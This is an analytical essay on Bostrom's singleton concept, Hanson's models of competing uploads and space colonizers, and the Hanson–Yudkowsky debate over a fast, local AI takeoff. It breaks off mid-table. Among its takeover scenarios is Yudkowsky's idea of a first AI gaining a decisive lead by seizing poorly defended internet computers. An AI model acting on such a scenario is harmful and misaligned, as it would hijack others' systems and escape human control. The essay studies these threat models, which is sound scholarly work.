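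Bostrom used the word "singleton" only in an appendix on whimpers, as the name of the remedy, and did not apply it to any of these regimes. He defined a singleton as an organization with "only one independent agent" at its highest level, gave a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence as examples, and wrote that it need not be a monolith. When he referred in 2005 to informal remarks published in 2002, he very probably meant this appendix. A reader of the whole paper could easily miss that the feared regimes and the proposed remedy have the same structure. They differ in whose goals they serve and in how many other goals they leave room for.

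### The argument from evolution

The appendix was an outline of *The Future of Human Evolution*, which Bostrom left half-written in 2001 and finished in 2004. He started from the possibility that the traits that spread fastest in the future won't be the ones people value. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population might double in days, and small differences in how well they competed would soon matter a great deal.

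He described two ways this could go wrong. In the first, uploads save effort by outsourcing arithmetic, then language, and eventually their personal decisions to specialized mental modules. Those that keep a whole mind lose ground to more efficient rivals. The result might be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody conscious in it. In the second, the workers remain conscious, but evolution favors endless dull labor over humor, love, art and play. Bostrom called beings that keep consciousness and such interests "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for a flourishing life. In 2002 he had called them "hobbyists".

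Hobbyists can lose ground relative to others or lose in absolute terms. Suppose two societies of uploads begin at the same size. One reinvests everything and doubles each month. The other spends a tenth of its gains on music and play, so it grows by 90 percent a month. The second society's share of the total falls to about 37 percent after ten months, 7 percent after fifty and 0.6 percent after a hundred. Yet after the first ten months it is more than 600 times its original size. It shrinks only when there is nothing left to grow into and the other society takes what it has.

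In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom counted even the first kind of loss as a disaster, because the faster society would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. That judgment assumes it matters how much of the universe goes to good uses. Someone who cares mainly about protecting the people who already exist could accept a shrinking share, as long as those people were safe.

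Bostrom considered whether play might survive as a signal. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is strong enough to carry it, and human art or wit may work similarly. But much of this display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads may reproduce by copying. They might also prove their qualities with less effort by letting an auditor inspect them, as a bank checks a customer's accounts rather than their watch. Some wasteful displays, such as gang violence, aren't worth keeping anyway.

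The remaining option is deliberate control. One approach is to prevent the ruthless types from arising. Error-checking could stop random mutations, but new traits could still emerge when uploads learn, grow or combine modules, and some people alive today would willingly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure. Preventing all of this might require a static society that forbids experimentation. Bostrom preferred to change the incentives, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing whole minds. He doubted that a free market would do this by itself. Powerful competitors might steal from the hobbyists or get laws written in their own favor, and the hobbyists' descendants might have different goals. Many people might also want hobbyists to exist in the far future, but each would prefer that others pay for it.

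Bostrom argued that a country that taxes its most productive members to support its hobbyists would grow more slowly than one that doesn't, so selection would start again between countries. The country might even drop the policy in advance, anticipating this. Only a power with no competitors at any higher level could sustain the policy, so Bostrom concluded that only a singleton can control evolution.

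The weakest part of this argument is the step from slower growth to defeat. To survive, a country that grows more slowly has to defend itself, which is easier than keeping up. Monteiro counted North Korea among the states that can deter the United States, which has a vastly larger economy. If defense keeps requiring fewer resources than attack, a hobbyist society could last for a very long time among more efficient ones. It still couldn't stop them from taking unclaimed resources, so Bostrom's argument is stronger as a claim about who will settle the universe than as one about who will survive.

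Bostrom raised a related difficulty himself. The two types might not fight as opposing sides, and hobbyists might bargain their way into various alliances. If advanced beings could permanently commit to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds, some hobbyists might end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed. He answered that the winning alliance could then enforce basic laws on its members, making it "a kind of singleton" reached by a wasteful and dangerous path.

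This answer is fair, but it makes "only a singleton" a less demanding conclusion than it sounds. A treaty among independent powers that held firmly enough to control evolution would itself be a singleton, so it could not be a counterexample. The argument supports a need for lasting coordination among everyone who could otherwise gain by defecting, but it gives no reason to prefer one ruler or one machine to a binding agreement. Bostrom did not claim that evolution will go wrong, and he warned that creating a singleton could raise the risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime.

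### What the 2005 note added

*What is a Singleton?* gave the concept its standard form. Its definition kept the single decision-making agency of the earlier texts and added two powers. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The first power covers the coup, which the 1998 wording had left unclear. The second excludes the island tribe if it controls too little of its surroundings, and would also exclude an alliance that only defended itself.

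| Year | What a singleton is | What Bostrom wrote about its prospects |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | A power without external competition | The singleton thesis: a permanent one will form fairly soon |
| 2002 | An organization with only one independent agent at the highest level | Whether one will form is an open question |
| 2004 | A world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level | One is the logical end of political integration, if that trend continues |
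| 2005 | A world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level | One will probably form eventually |

Bostrom's definition also depends on who is within reach. Several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another, but a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were nearby. A world government could therefore stop being a singleton if a Martian colony declared independence, even if Earth was governed as before.

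Bostrom listed four problems that a good singleton could avoid: arms races, which are costly even when they don't lead to war; the race to colonize space; the harmful kind of evolution; and extreme inequality. In the last case, a state, a small group or even one person gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. He noted that the winner might well form a singleton too, but argued that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. This argument supports creating a particular kind of singleton early, but doesn't support singletons in general.

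The main disadvantage of a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilization does. Suppose there are ten states of equal size, each with a one in ten chance of turning tyrannical. On average, a tenth of humanity will live under tyranny, the same average as for a singleton with the same chance. The difference lies in what happens afterward. A bad state may lose ground to competitors or be invaded. Its people can leave, ideas and technology can come in from abroad, and better-run countries can inspire reform or revolution. None of this can help the subjects of a bad singleton, because no society exists outside it. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within it, though they could only help if the singleton allowed them enough independence to resist it.

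He also expected some singletons, but not all, to need extra layers of bureaucracy. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, while staying almost undetectable in daily life. This applies the 1998 upload example to a whole society.

The last disadvantage was the cost and risk of creating a singleton by force, which Bostrom discussed using the phrase "a multipolar world". He didn't define "multipolar" or cite any of the scholars who had argued about polarity. He wrote of "opposing agencies", where Waltz would have written of states, and didn't say how many there were, so "multipolar" already covered any group strong enough to resist. The online text of *The Future of Human Evolution*, which Bostrom later revised, contains a similar borrowing. There he doubted that a war over resources would be a "neatly bipolar contest between two grand coalitions",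 using "bipolar" to refer to hostile camps rather than the number of great powers.

### The singleton hypothesis

The 2005 version of the singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called this an open question but thought it more likely true than not. The hypothesis is much more cautious than his 1998 thesis, which was that a permanent singleton would form before long. The newer version sets no date, so, like Wendt's prediction of a world state, it can't be proved wrong by any particular time. It also doesn't require permanence, so a singleton that formed and collapsed within a year would make it true.

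His first evidence was the historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to multinational organizations and regional alliances. If the trend continues, it ends in a single order. In 2004 he had warned against judging it by short-term changes in international affairs, which is reasonable for a trend that covers thousands of years. But the record is more mixed than the list suggests. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up. The final step may also be less likely than the earlier ones, because groups have often merged to defend themselves against other groups, and a world about to unite would have no outsiders to fear.

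The second piece of evidence was technology. Surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, better communications and AI might all make a singleton easier to form. Cryptography might make it harder, at least for a singleton that relies on strong central control. Bostrom also thought that a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) could give one agency a decisive lead, which it could use to stop others from catching up. This argument is separate from the historical one, because either a sudden lead or political integration could produce a singleton without the other.

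Finally, people might come to want a singleton if problems that only it could solve became more pressing, especially after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations, which Bostrom called the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, both followed world wars. They show that disaster can create support for new institutions, but neither had anything like the two powers in his definition. He also acknowledged that people might successfully resist a singleton if its costs and risks outweighed its benefits.

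Bostrom wrote that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", by which he meant durable. Surveillance and mind control could let it prevent any internal challenge from emerging, and by definition it has no external ones. He had warned in 2002 that the same technologies could make a misguided world government permanent, so durability is desirable only if the singleton is good. The definition also nearly guarantees durability, since an agency that can prevent every threat to itself will last as long as it can do so. It is uncertain whether any real institution could keep that ability for millions of years.

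Distance is the most obvious obstacle. In a 2024 essay for Splice Today, Kenneth Silber doubted that humanity will form a singleton, partly because space colonization might produce many societies with nobody in overall charge. Bostrom had offered a solution in a note to *The Future of Human Evolution*. A singleton could give all its colonizers a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including one requiring them to pass this desire on to their descendants. As technology improved, the colonizers would have to check each new generation more strictly, so that the probability of defection approached zero. The singleton could also delay colonization until its methods of control were good enough.

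Even if the risk approaches zero, eventual defection is almost certain if the risk falls too slowly. Suppose the chance of defection in a single line of descent is 1 in 100 for the first generation, 1 in 101 for the second, 1 in 102 for the third, and so on. After 99 generations, the chance that nobody has defected is only 50 percent, and it keeps falling toward zero. If the risk instead starts at 1 in 100 and halves with each generation, the total risk never exceeds 2 percent. The checks must therefore improve quickly, and even faster if each colony founds several others.

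### Can a moral code be an agent?

Colonizers that obey the same laws across interstellar distances would act together without waiting for orders. In 2005, Bostrom broadened the idea to include singletons with no central authority. One could form if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values. The shared values and everyone who held them would then be an "agency" in Bostrom's broad sense. Another could form around a moral code under which followers treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough agents followed the code and could detect and punish violations, the rest would have a selfish reason to join.

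Shared values don't always produce common action. If everyone wants the greatest total pleasure in the world, one of the goals Bostrom listed in 1997, they have little reason to fight. People who each want the greatest pleasure for themselves also share a value in a sense, but they may fight over everything. Even people with identical goals need some way to agree on a plan, as two drivers do when each wants to let the other pass. Convergence on the same values could produce something like a single agent, but only if the values concern the same outcome and the people who hold them can coordinate.

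The moral code is a harder case. A code that forbids attacking its followers and requires everyone to shun those who do could end war if it spread everywhere. But people couldn't use it to choose between two plans for stopping an asteroid, set a tax on outsourcing or divide up a newly discovered territory, and the second power in Bostrom's definition calls for such decisions. Bostrom himself said the code must be prescriptive enough to produce "effectively coordinated goal-oriented behavior" across the whole of society. To meet that condition in a changing world, the code would need a procedure for settling new questions, such as a vote or a court. It would then really be a constitution, and the agency would be the procedure together with the people who carry out its decisions.

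A strict reading of "decision-making agency" would therefore exclude most moral codes. Bostrom's broader reading includes some of them, but it also means that a world with many powers can be a singleton. Waltz would call a world multipolar and anarchic if it had five great powers and no government above them. If those powers all followed a detailed moral code that coordinated them well enough and held firmly enough, Bostrom could call the same world a singleton.

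## Hanson's competitive futures, 1994 to 2016

Hanson published his first detailed picture of a future full of competing agents in 1994, four years before Bostrom's earliest known definition of a singleton. Hanson thanked Bostrom for comments on a 1998 paper about space colonization, and Bostrom thanked Hanson for comments on *The Future of Human Evolution*, where he relied on Hanson for the economics of copied minds. In his 2005 note, Bostrom wrote that Hanson's model predicts a wasteful colonization race "in the absence of a singleton". Hanson himself wanted to know what ordinary economics implies once people can copy workers, or once settlers can claim a star by getting there first. He hadn't set out to describe a world without a singleton.

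### Cheap copies and falling wages

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that AI is extremely hard to design and that people learn to copy brains into software first. Copying a brain takes less understanding than designing one, because engineers would need only a good model of each small unit, such as a brain cell or synapse, and a scan of how the units connect. They wouldn't need to know how the whole brain thinks. Programmers can similarly move a program to a new kind of computer without working out why it was written as it was.

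An upload could do any job its real or virtual body allowed, starting with work such as mathematics and writing novels. Its copies would need no upbringing or training, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build computers and bodies for them, provided someone paid.

Hanson's example was a contract lawyer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she earns $50 an hour and that the hardware and energy for a copy of her cost $1 an hour. A copy that finds work at $50 has $49 left after those costs. Even if it starts in debt for its hardware, it can repay the loan and still consider its life worth living, so lenders have a good reason to offer the money. As new copies add to the supply of legal labor, the wage falls to $40 and then to $20. At $20 a copy still earns twenty times what it costs to run, so the copying can continue.

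Copying stops when nobody is willing to make another copy at the going wage. Suppose most uploaded lawyers stop copying themselves once a copy would earn less than $20, a dozen stop at $5, and another dozen stop at $1.50. Copies of the last dozen end up doing nearly all the legal work, and every other lawyer has to accept $1.50 or find something else to do. The majority's reluctance doesn't protect wages unless they can forcibly prevent the minority from copying.

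The argument also requires competition within the minority. If all twelve agreed to limit their copies, or if only one lawyer were willing to work so cheaply, the wage could stay just under $5. Hanson noted that a family of copies might centralize its decisions about copying to control prices. So the fall in wages depends on how many independent decision-makers there are.

A human lawyer can't live on $1.50 an hour, but Hanson expected total wealth to rise, because clients would get far more legal work for their money and investors would earn interest on the loans. Someone who owned shares in the lending firms could stop working and still get richer, while someone whose only asset was the ability to work would lose almost everything. He advised people to diversify before uploads arrived, if possible by selling fractions of their future wages. If they didn't, governments could tax uploads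 and compensate the losers. He added in a note that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

He also expected copying to change what the typical person wants. Investors would look for capable people who valued life even when it was hard or short, because such people were the most likely to repay them. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would make up a shrinking share of the population, while those who copied themselves for pleasure alone would multiply for a while and then run short of money. Over many generations, selection would favor the values that brought a lineage the highest long-term financial return. Those values might include some leisure, but not frills that did nothing for productivity.

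Bostrom later treated a similar outcome as a catastrophe. Hanson thought that uploads who chose many poor copies over one rich one were getting what they preferred, as parents do when they choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. This is a reasonable answer for those who make the choice, but not for anyone who cares what kinds of lives will exist, because selection determines which preferences remain to be satisfied.

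Hanson doubted that a ban on uploads would work. Without a world government or strong agreements between countries, someone would eventually develop them anyway, and even a world government might miss covert copying. He also argued that delay would make things worse, because computers would keep improving. The first few dozen uploads could then run so fast and copy themselves so cheaply that they filled almost every job before anyone else had a chance.

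### The race for empty stars

Hanson's next model concerned competition without law. He announced it on the Extropians list in March 1998. The July version, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), describes a wave of colonization spreading between "oases", such as stars with useful resources. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Hanson assumed that colonists vary in their values, that each colony can act on its own, and that the wave has been spreading for a very long time. He also assumed that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before arriving there.

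If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, it founds N/A new colonies on average. If each journey covers a distance x, and the time from one landing to the next is T, the wave advances at speed x/T. Hanson showed that the colonists who end up at the front are those who spread as fast as they can without dying out, which means making x/T as large as possible while keeping N/A at 1 or more.

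The invented figures below compare two groups whose seeds all fly at half the speed of light.

| | Patient colonists | Hurried colonists |
|---|---|---|
| Years spent at each star | 100 | 30 |
| Seeds launched | 100 | 10 |
| Seeds that survive | 10 | 1 |
| Length of journey | 10 light-years, 20 years | 10 light-years, 20 years |
| Average speed | 8% of light speed | 20% of light speed |

The patient colonists multiply tenfold in each generation, while the hurried ones only replace themselves. But after 600 years the hurried colonists are 120 light-years from home, compared with 50 for the patient ones, so the hurried ones get first choice of everything. Any group at the front that left more than one surviving colony per generation could give up the surplus to move faster by launching sooner. Eventually, front-line colonists put almost everything they have into seeds, and nearly all of the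 seeds die.

Much of the spending would go into making seeds tougher. Suppose one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey and that the danger is the same in every light-year. A seed that can penetrate twice as much dust effectively faces a journey half as long, so its chance of survival is the square root of one in a trillion, or one in a million. Hanson calculated that a million of these tougher seeds are therefore worth as much as a trillion plain ones.

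An agreement to travel more slowly would be hard to keep, because whoever broke it would get the best stars. Wei Dai, another member of the list, asked in March 1998 about enforcing property rights. Hanson answered that the resources needed to catch a cheat rise roughly exponentially with the cheat's head start. The cheat already moves at the fastest speed colonists can sustain, so pursuers have to go faster and will lose more seeds than they replace. If each generation of pursuers is half the size of the one before, a chase of ten generations needs about a thousand times as many pursuers at the start as at the end.

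Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the thick trunks. The colonists would use up the resources that support fast growth and ignore slower projects, such as collecting most of a star's light. He was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and he argued that a region could look empty and unused long after a wave of colonists had passed through it. The waste therefore includes the resources that colonists spend on doomed seeds and the much larger amount that nobody stays to use.

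It's unclear how much would be lost. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) describes a race between "Eudaimonians", who turn star systems into homes for happy people, and "Locusts", who care only about expanding quickly. The Locusts' advantage could be small if the Eudaimonians postponed their enjoyment, racing exactly as the Locusts do while at the front and settling down at any star where they had fallen too far behind to lead again. Hanson's prediction that stragglers will rush after the wave assumes that they keep the preferences of their ancestors at the front. But selection at the front acts on what colonists do there, so a plan to race first and live well later might survive it.

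*Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. A civilization that could send probes very long distances with limited resources could settle a vast region in a few generations, so its original values would have a better chance of lasting.

Hanson (2008) returned to the subject and wrote that the mix of colonists will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The colonists in his model have no enforceable rule about who owns an empty star.

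### A superintelligence that "is not singular"

In July 1998, seven weeks before Bostrom defined the singleton on the Extropians list, two of the list's members, Clemmensen and Hanson, disagreed about whether Hanson's model could apply to a superintelligence. Clemmensen had said that nobody can assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might choose to do, unless physics rules it out. Hanson offered the colonization paper as a counterexample because it made mathematical predictions about an important part of life after the singularity.

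Clemmensen replied on 20 July that the paper was well reasoned but started from unsupported assumptions, mainly that the superintelligence wants to expand and that it "is not singular". Clemmensen argued that even if Hanson's conclusions followed, a superintelligence might check the reasoning, see where competition leads, and infer that all superintelligences will want to merge. Clemmensen also thought selection was irrelevant because it needs a population, and the only superintelligence that matters to us is the one our own singularity produces, which would control its own motives.

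The next day, Hanson answered that his argument required only that some parts of our descendants expand, with some variation in how they did it, not that our descendants as a whole want to expand. He was puzzled by the idea of a "singular" entity with no copying or mutation in any of its parts, and asked if it would use separate modules to deal with complexity. He suspected that the word "singular" was the key to their disagreement. On motives, he said that human cultures have long had a lot of control over what they teach their young, yet selection has still had a large effect on which cultures exist today.

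Hanson is right that a mind spread over many light-years has to let distant parts act without waiting for instructions, and that selection can start if a few of them copy themselves more eagerly than the rest. This is a reason not to assume unity, but it doesn't show that unity is impossible. If each part checked its copies for changes in their goals, as Bostrom later proposed for a singleton's colonizers, there might be too little variation for selection to work on. On either view, whether anything can control how the parts reproduce matters more than whether the superintelligence is one mind.

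### *The Age of Em*

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expanded the 1994 essay into a book. He assumed that emulations become cheap, perhaps within a century, and that people still understand brains too poorly to redesign them beyond a limited set of adjustments. He then applied standard results from economics and other fields to one part of life after another, usually assuming competitive markets and light regulation. His main estimates were these:

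| Feature of the em era | Hanson's estimate |
|---|---|
| Time for the economy to double | About a month, compared with about 15 years now |
| Typical speed of an em's mind | 1,000 times human speed |
| Wages | Within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities |
| Clans that earn most of the wages | About 1,000 |
| Length of the era | A year or two |

The wage estimate makes the 1994 argument more precise. Hanson thought wages would fall to this level once competing ems had come from about 1,000 scanned humans and about 1,000 useful adjustments were available. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run, the worker who used to earn $50 would earn no more than about $4. Hanson pointed out that this poverty needn't involve hunger, sickness or dirt, since ems can have comfortable virtual homes very cheaply. They would work most of the time, perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience.

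A clan consists of all the copies of one original human. Hanson expected competition to leave most of the work to the most productive clans, each with its own well-known name, such as "John". According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, a clan could contain billions or even trillions of ems. Members would trust each other more than identical twins do, so clans would borrow money, negotiate wages, take part in politics and accept legal liability as units. "Spurs" would do most of the work. These are copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire when the day is over.

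The growth estimate is based partly on how fast machines can reproduce themselves. Some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Today's economy still couldn't double that fast, because the new machines would need workers, who take about twenty years to raise. In an em economy, factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. The estimate is also based on past jumps in growth. Farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies grew much faster than farming ones. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

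This growth would seem much slower to the ems. At 1,000 times human speed, a typical em would experience a calendar month as about 83 years, so it would see the economy double once in a human lifetime. The whole era might last only two calendar years, but that is 2,000 years of experience, about as long as from the Roman Empire to today, so an order that looked dangerously brief to humans could seem very durable to ems.

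Humans would quickly have to retire. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that they would be rich as a group and get richer fast. If investments grew as fast as an economy that doubles every month, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. But the investor would need to have the $1,000 to begin with and still legally own the investment at the end.

### Objections and replies

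In Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan listed ten complaints about the book. He thought its growth rate was the craziest claim, because hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources, would slow things down. An economy can double every month only if everything it can't do without also doubles every month. If computers take a month but power stations take a year, and nothing can replace the power stations, the economy can't keep doubling faster than once a year. In a passage from the book that Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson answers partly that a more competitive economy would replace inefficient arrangements faster. That would help with bad habits and badly run firms but much less with shortages of land or copper. The monthly figure is one of the least certain in the book, but the fall in wages doesn't depend on it. Wages would fall as long as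 the supply of copies grew faster than the demand for work.

Caplan also argued that employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with little personal life, rather than a thousand assorted high achievers, and would treat the copies as slaves. Hanson had written that slavery is possible among ems but that low wages remove most of the profit. If free ems accept $1.50 an hour and cost $1 to run, an owner who pays a slave nothing gains at most 50 cents an hour. When a reader of the Econlib post suggested that humans would simply control the ems, Hanson replied that control isn't always so easy, and compared it to how little control stockholders have over public companies.

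This dispute affects how many agents the em world contains. If ems can own property and sign contracts, the clans are agents, and there are about a thousand large ones. If ems are obedient property, the agents are their owners, of whom there might be thousands or only three. Hanson challenged Caplan to estimate how accurate the book was compared with other academics' forecasts. Caplan replied that if he was right about who would be copied, at least 90 percent of the book's details were wrong. Hanson added this reply to *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias.

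Hanson had described humans as living "on the margins" of em society. Caplan objected that people who own most of the wealth are not on the margins. In a second Econlib post (2016), he quoted Hanson, who had responded to a related criticism by calling such points complaints about language. A more serious question was whether humans could keep their wealth. In the book, Hanson compared them to today's retirees. Workers don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because this would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because workers have social ties to retirees. Ems could have similar reasons to leave humans alone if ems and humans shared the same institutions.

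Caplan replied that ems live through so many generations in a human year that even a small risk would add up. If each generation has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, he calculated, the chance is around 40 percent per human year. This requires about 100 generations in a year. At Hanson's typical speed, a year contains 1,000 years of experience, or 40 generations of 25 years, and the chance is about 18 percent. Over an era of two years it is about 33 percent, which is still alarming. Hanson's best response is that the risk needn't be the same in each generation, since a system of property that has lasted for a thousand years may be harder to overturn than a new one. (Caplan himself thought that ems would be too docile to revolt. His calculation was meant to show where Hanson's own assumptions lead.)

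Other reviewers accepted more of the book's reasoning but doubted its starting point. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed it in *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). Hanson wrote in *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that Alexander accepted nearly all of its claims about what ems would do, but that they disagreed about, among other things, how likely such a world is. Bayesian Investor (2016) questioned the assumption that ems would experience many centuries without anyone building AI from scratch or learning to change ems dramatically. This is a strong assumption, because researchers in that society could think a thousand times faster than today's and copy themselves at will.

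The writer Calum Chace thought it dogmatic of Hanson to insist that AI would produce little of interest before uploads, or "ems", arrived. Hanson replied in *Chace on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that expecting one of two events to come first is no more dogmatic than expecting the other. That was a fair reply in 2016, but events have since favored Chace. AI agents already do skilled work, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Parts of Hanson's argument would still apply to AI workers, because anyone with the hardware can copy them too. The parts that depend on ems being recognizably human, such as their clans, friendships and retirement, are much harder to apply to AI.

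### A market under law

Hanson didn't use the word "multipolar" in the 1994 essay or in his chapter summaries of *The Age of Em*. Other people applied the label, above all Bostrom, whose 2014 book used the em economy in its discussion of multipolar outcomes. The label fits as AI writers use it, because no single agent is in control, but the competitors Hanson described have little in common with great powers.

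Waltz compared states to firms, but firms have courts and police to protect them and states don't. Hanson's clans are much more like firms. They compete for jobs, loans and customers, and a clan that falls behind loses work instead of territory. The law can hold a whole clan responsible for what one member does. A police officer can make a spur that searches private records, reports only the crimes it finds, and then ends. If the law works, a clan doesn't need an army to survive, so its rivals have less reason to fear it.

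Hanson had made the political side of this argument in 1994. He asked why short people don't rise up one night and kill all the tall people. He answered that they have tall friends and know another group might be next. By contrast, he wrote, violence has been more common among neighboring nations, segregated classes and slaves. He advised letting uploads live, trade and borrow within the same institutions as everyone else, and warned against imposing heavy special taxes on them or treating them as property. In a note, he extended the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

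Hanson's em world could still contain great powers, because he expected most ems to live in a few huge city-states. He thought large cities would mean fewer small wars but more big ones. Unless the cities shared a legal system, each would have to look after its own safety, as Waltz's states do. An em world could therefore have a market within each city and be multipolar, in the diplomatic sense, among cities. Hanson also noted that strong global coordination could prevent the mass copying that drives wages down, but would require surveillance that is hard to manage. Bostrom wanted a singleton to provide much the same coordination.

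Hanson's two models both lack a singleton, but their outcomes differ. Ems compete under enforceable property rights, and total wealth rises even as wages fall. The colonists have no such rights over empty stars, and they burn the resources they reach. In a note to *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom accepted that strict enforcement of property rights might confine the damage to resources that the losing side didn't already own. Hanson's em world is also compatible with Bostrom's hypothesis, which is only that a singleton will form eventually, because one could form after the em era. Hanson thought that era would end once someone built human-level AI cheaply or learned to redesign minds, and in 1994 he found it particularly hard to see past that point.

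Hanson has continued to expect very fast growth but now puts less weight on a precise date. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply to one of his later posts, quotes him as expecting the economy to enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, and afterward the economy might double every few months or faster. He explained that growth rates have been relatively steady because most innovations are tiny compared with the world economy. He drew on the same view of innovation in 2008 when he argued against the idea that one AI could suddenly outgrow everyone else.

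## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, 2008 to 2013

Yudkowsky was the best-known advocate of the idea that one AI could suddenly outgrow everyone else, and he had favored a single mind since his messages to the Extropians list in 1998. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he imagined a "Sysop", short for system operator, a superintelligence that runs the matter in human space much as an operating system runs a computer. The Sysop would let people do as they liked but wouldn't carry out any act that violated another person's rights. It would be a singleton by any of Bostrom's definitions, and the arrangement closely resembles his example of uploads who are physically unable to injure each other.

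In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI was likely to get that far ahead, in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts with some of the comments, guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, and later material. Much of the book is about method. Hanson wanted to forecast with concepts that had already worked on familiar cases, such as economists' models of growth. Yudkowsky thought those models held the design of minds fixed, and so left out what would happen when someone redesigned them.

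### A fast and local jump

Yudkowsky expected a fast, local increase in capability, which he called "AI go FOOM". "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "local" meant inside one system. He expected this system to get so far ahead that it could quickly produce technology people would need decades to develop. He later wrote that a rise lasting two years would still support his argument. Even a week is long enough for a processor running at two billion cycles a second to take about 10¹⁵ sequential steps.

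Yudkowsky's main reason was recursive self-improvement. An AI that invents a better way to store memories can rewrite itself to use it, then work on the next problem with a better mind. People invented farming and science, but their brains stayed roughly the same. He compared the difference to that between spending a bond's interest, which brings in the same amount every year, and reinvesting it, which produces compound growth.

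Whether the process takes off depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky called this number k, after the symbol in nuclear physics for the number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to about ten in all, and then the process stops. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round after the first brings more than a hundred times as many improvements as the first did. He concluded that a self-improving AI will probably either stall or explode. A steady pace that people could follow would require further improvements to get harder at just the right rate.

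Yudkowsky also asked what would happen to the growth of computing power if the researchers ran on computers. If computers double in speed every 18 months while humans do the research, and the researchers then speed up with the machines, the second doubling takes nine months, the third takes four and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into three years. He called his early version of this argument "horrifyingly naive" and expected physical limits to end the process at some point, but he thought it would be very odd if the old pace continued.

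The calculation assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. If nine of the first 18 months go to building factories, and construction doesn't speed up, the doublings take 18 months, then 13.5, then 11.25, and never less than nine. Hanson had this kind of problem in mind when he objected that growth usually depends on dozens of factors. A model that includes only two factors that speed each other up can produce growth that accelerates without limit.

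Self-improvement explains why progress might be fast, but not why it would stay with one AI. Yudkowsky's explanation for that was that different AIs would find it hard to share what they learn. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, he wrote, their thoughts are effectively in different languages. Sharing is harder still if different teams designed them. He pointed out that AI programmers in 2008 almost never bought ready-made knowledge for a new system, and usually had it learn from raw examples. Improvements to an AI's own code would be at least as hard to pass on. An AI clever enough to understand and adapt another's improvements could probably do AI research itself, and he expected the intelligence explosion to have begun by then.

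Yudkowsky thought the first AI might also gain an advantage in resources by taking over large numbers of poorly defended computers on the internet and then defending them against other AIs. He also thought one large mind could do things that many small ones could not. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. This is his most direct reason to expect one AI to beat a whole economy of lesser ones. Hanson thought it was more useful to compare individuals with large groups of people, who have built things that no individual could.

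### Why Hanson expected many winners

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text to about a thousand people. The team had a long head start in an important technology, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the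 small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people who used them, so most of the self-improvement loop was missing.

Hanson also listed conditions that widen or narrow the leading competitor's advantage. A lead grows if past wins help with the next one, if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if the first to arrive can easily take resources. It shrinks if competitors buy from each other, own shares in each other, follow the same standards, or can easily find out what the others are doing. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added a few, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. So they largely agreed on which factors would determine whether there was one winner or many, but disagreed about how strong each would be for AI.

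For evidence, Hanson turned to the three earlier events that he thought had greatly increased the rate of growth.

| Event | How far the first movers displaced others, in Hanson's account |
|---|---|
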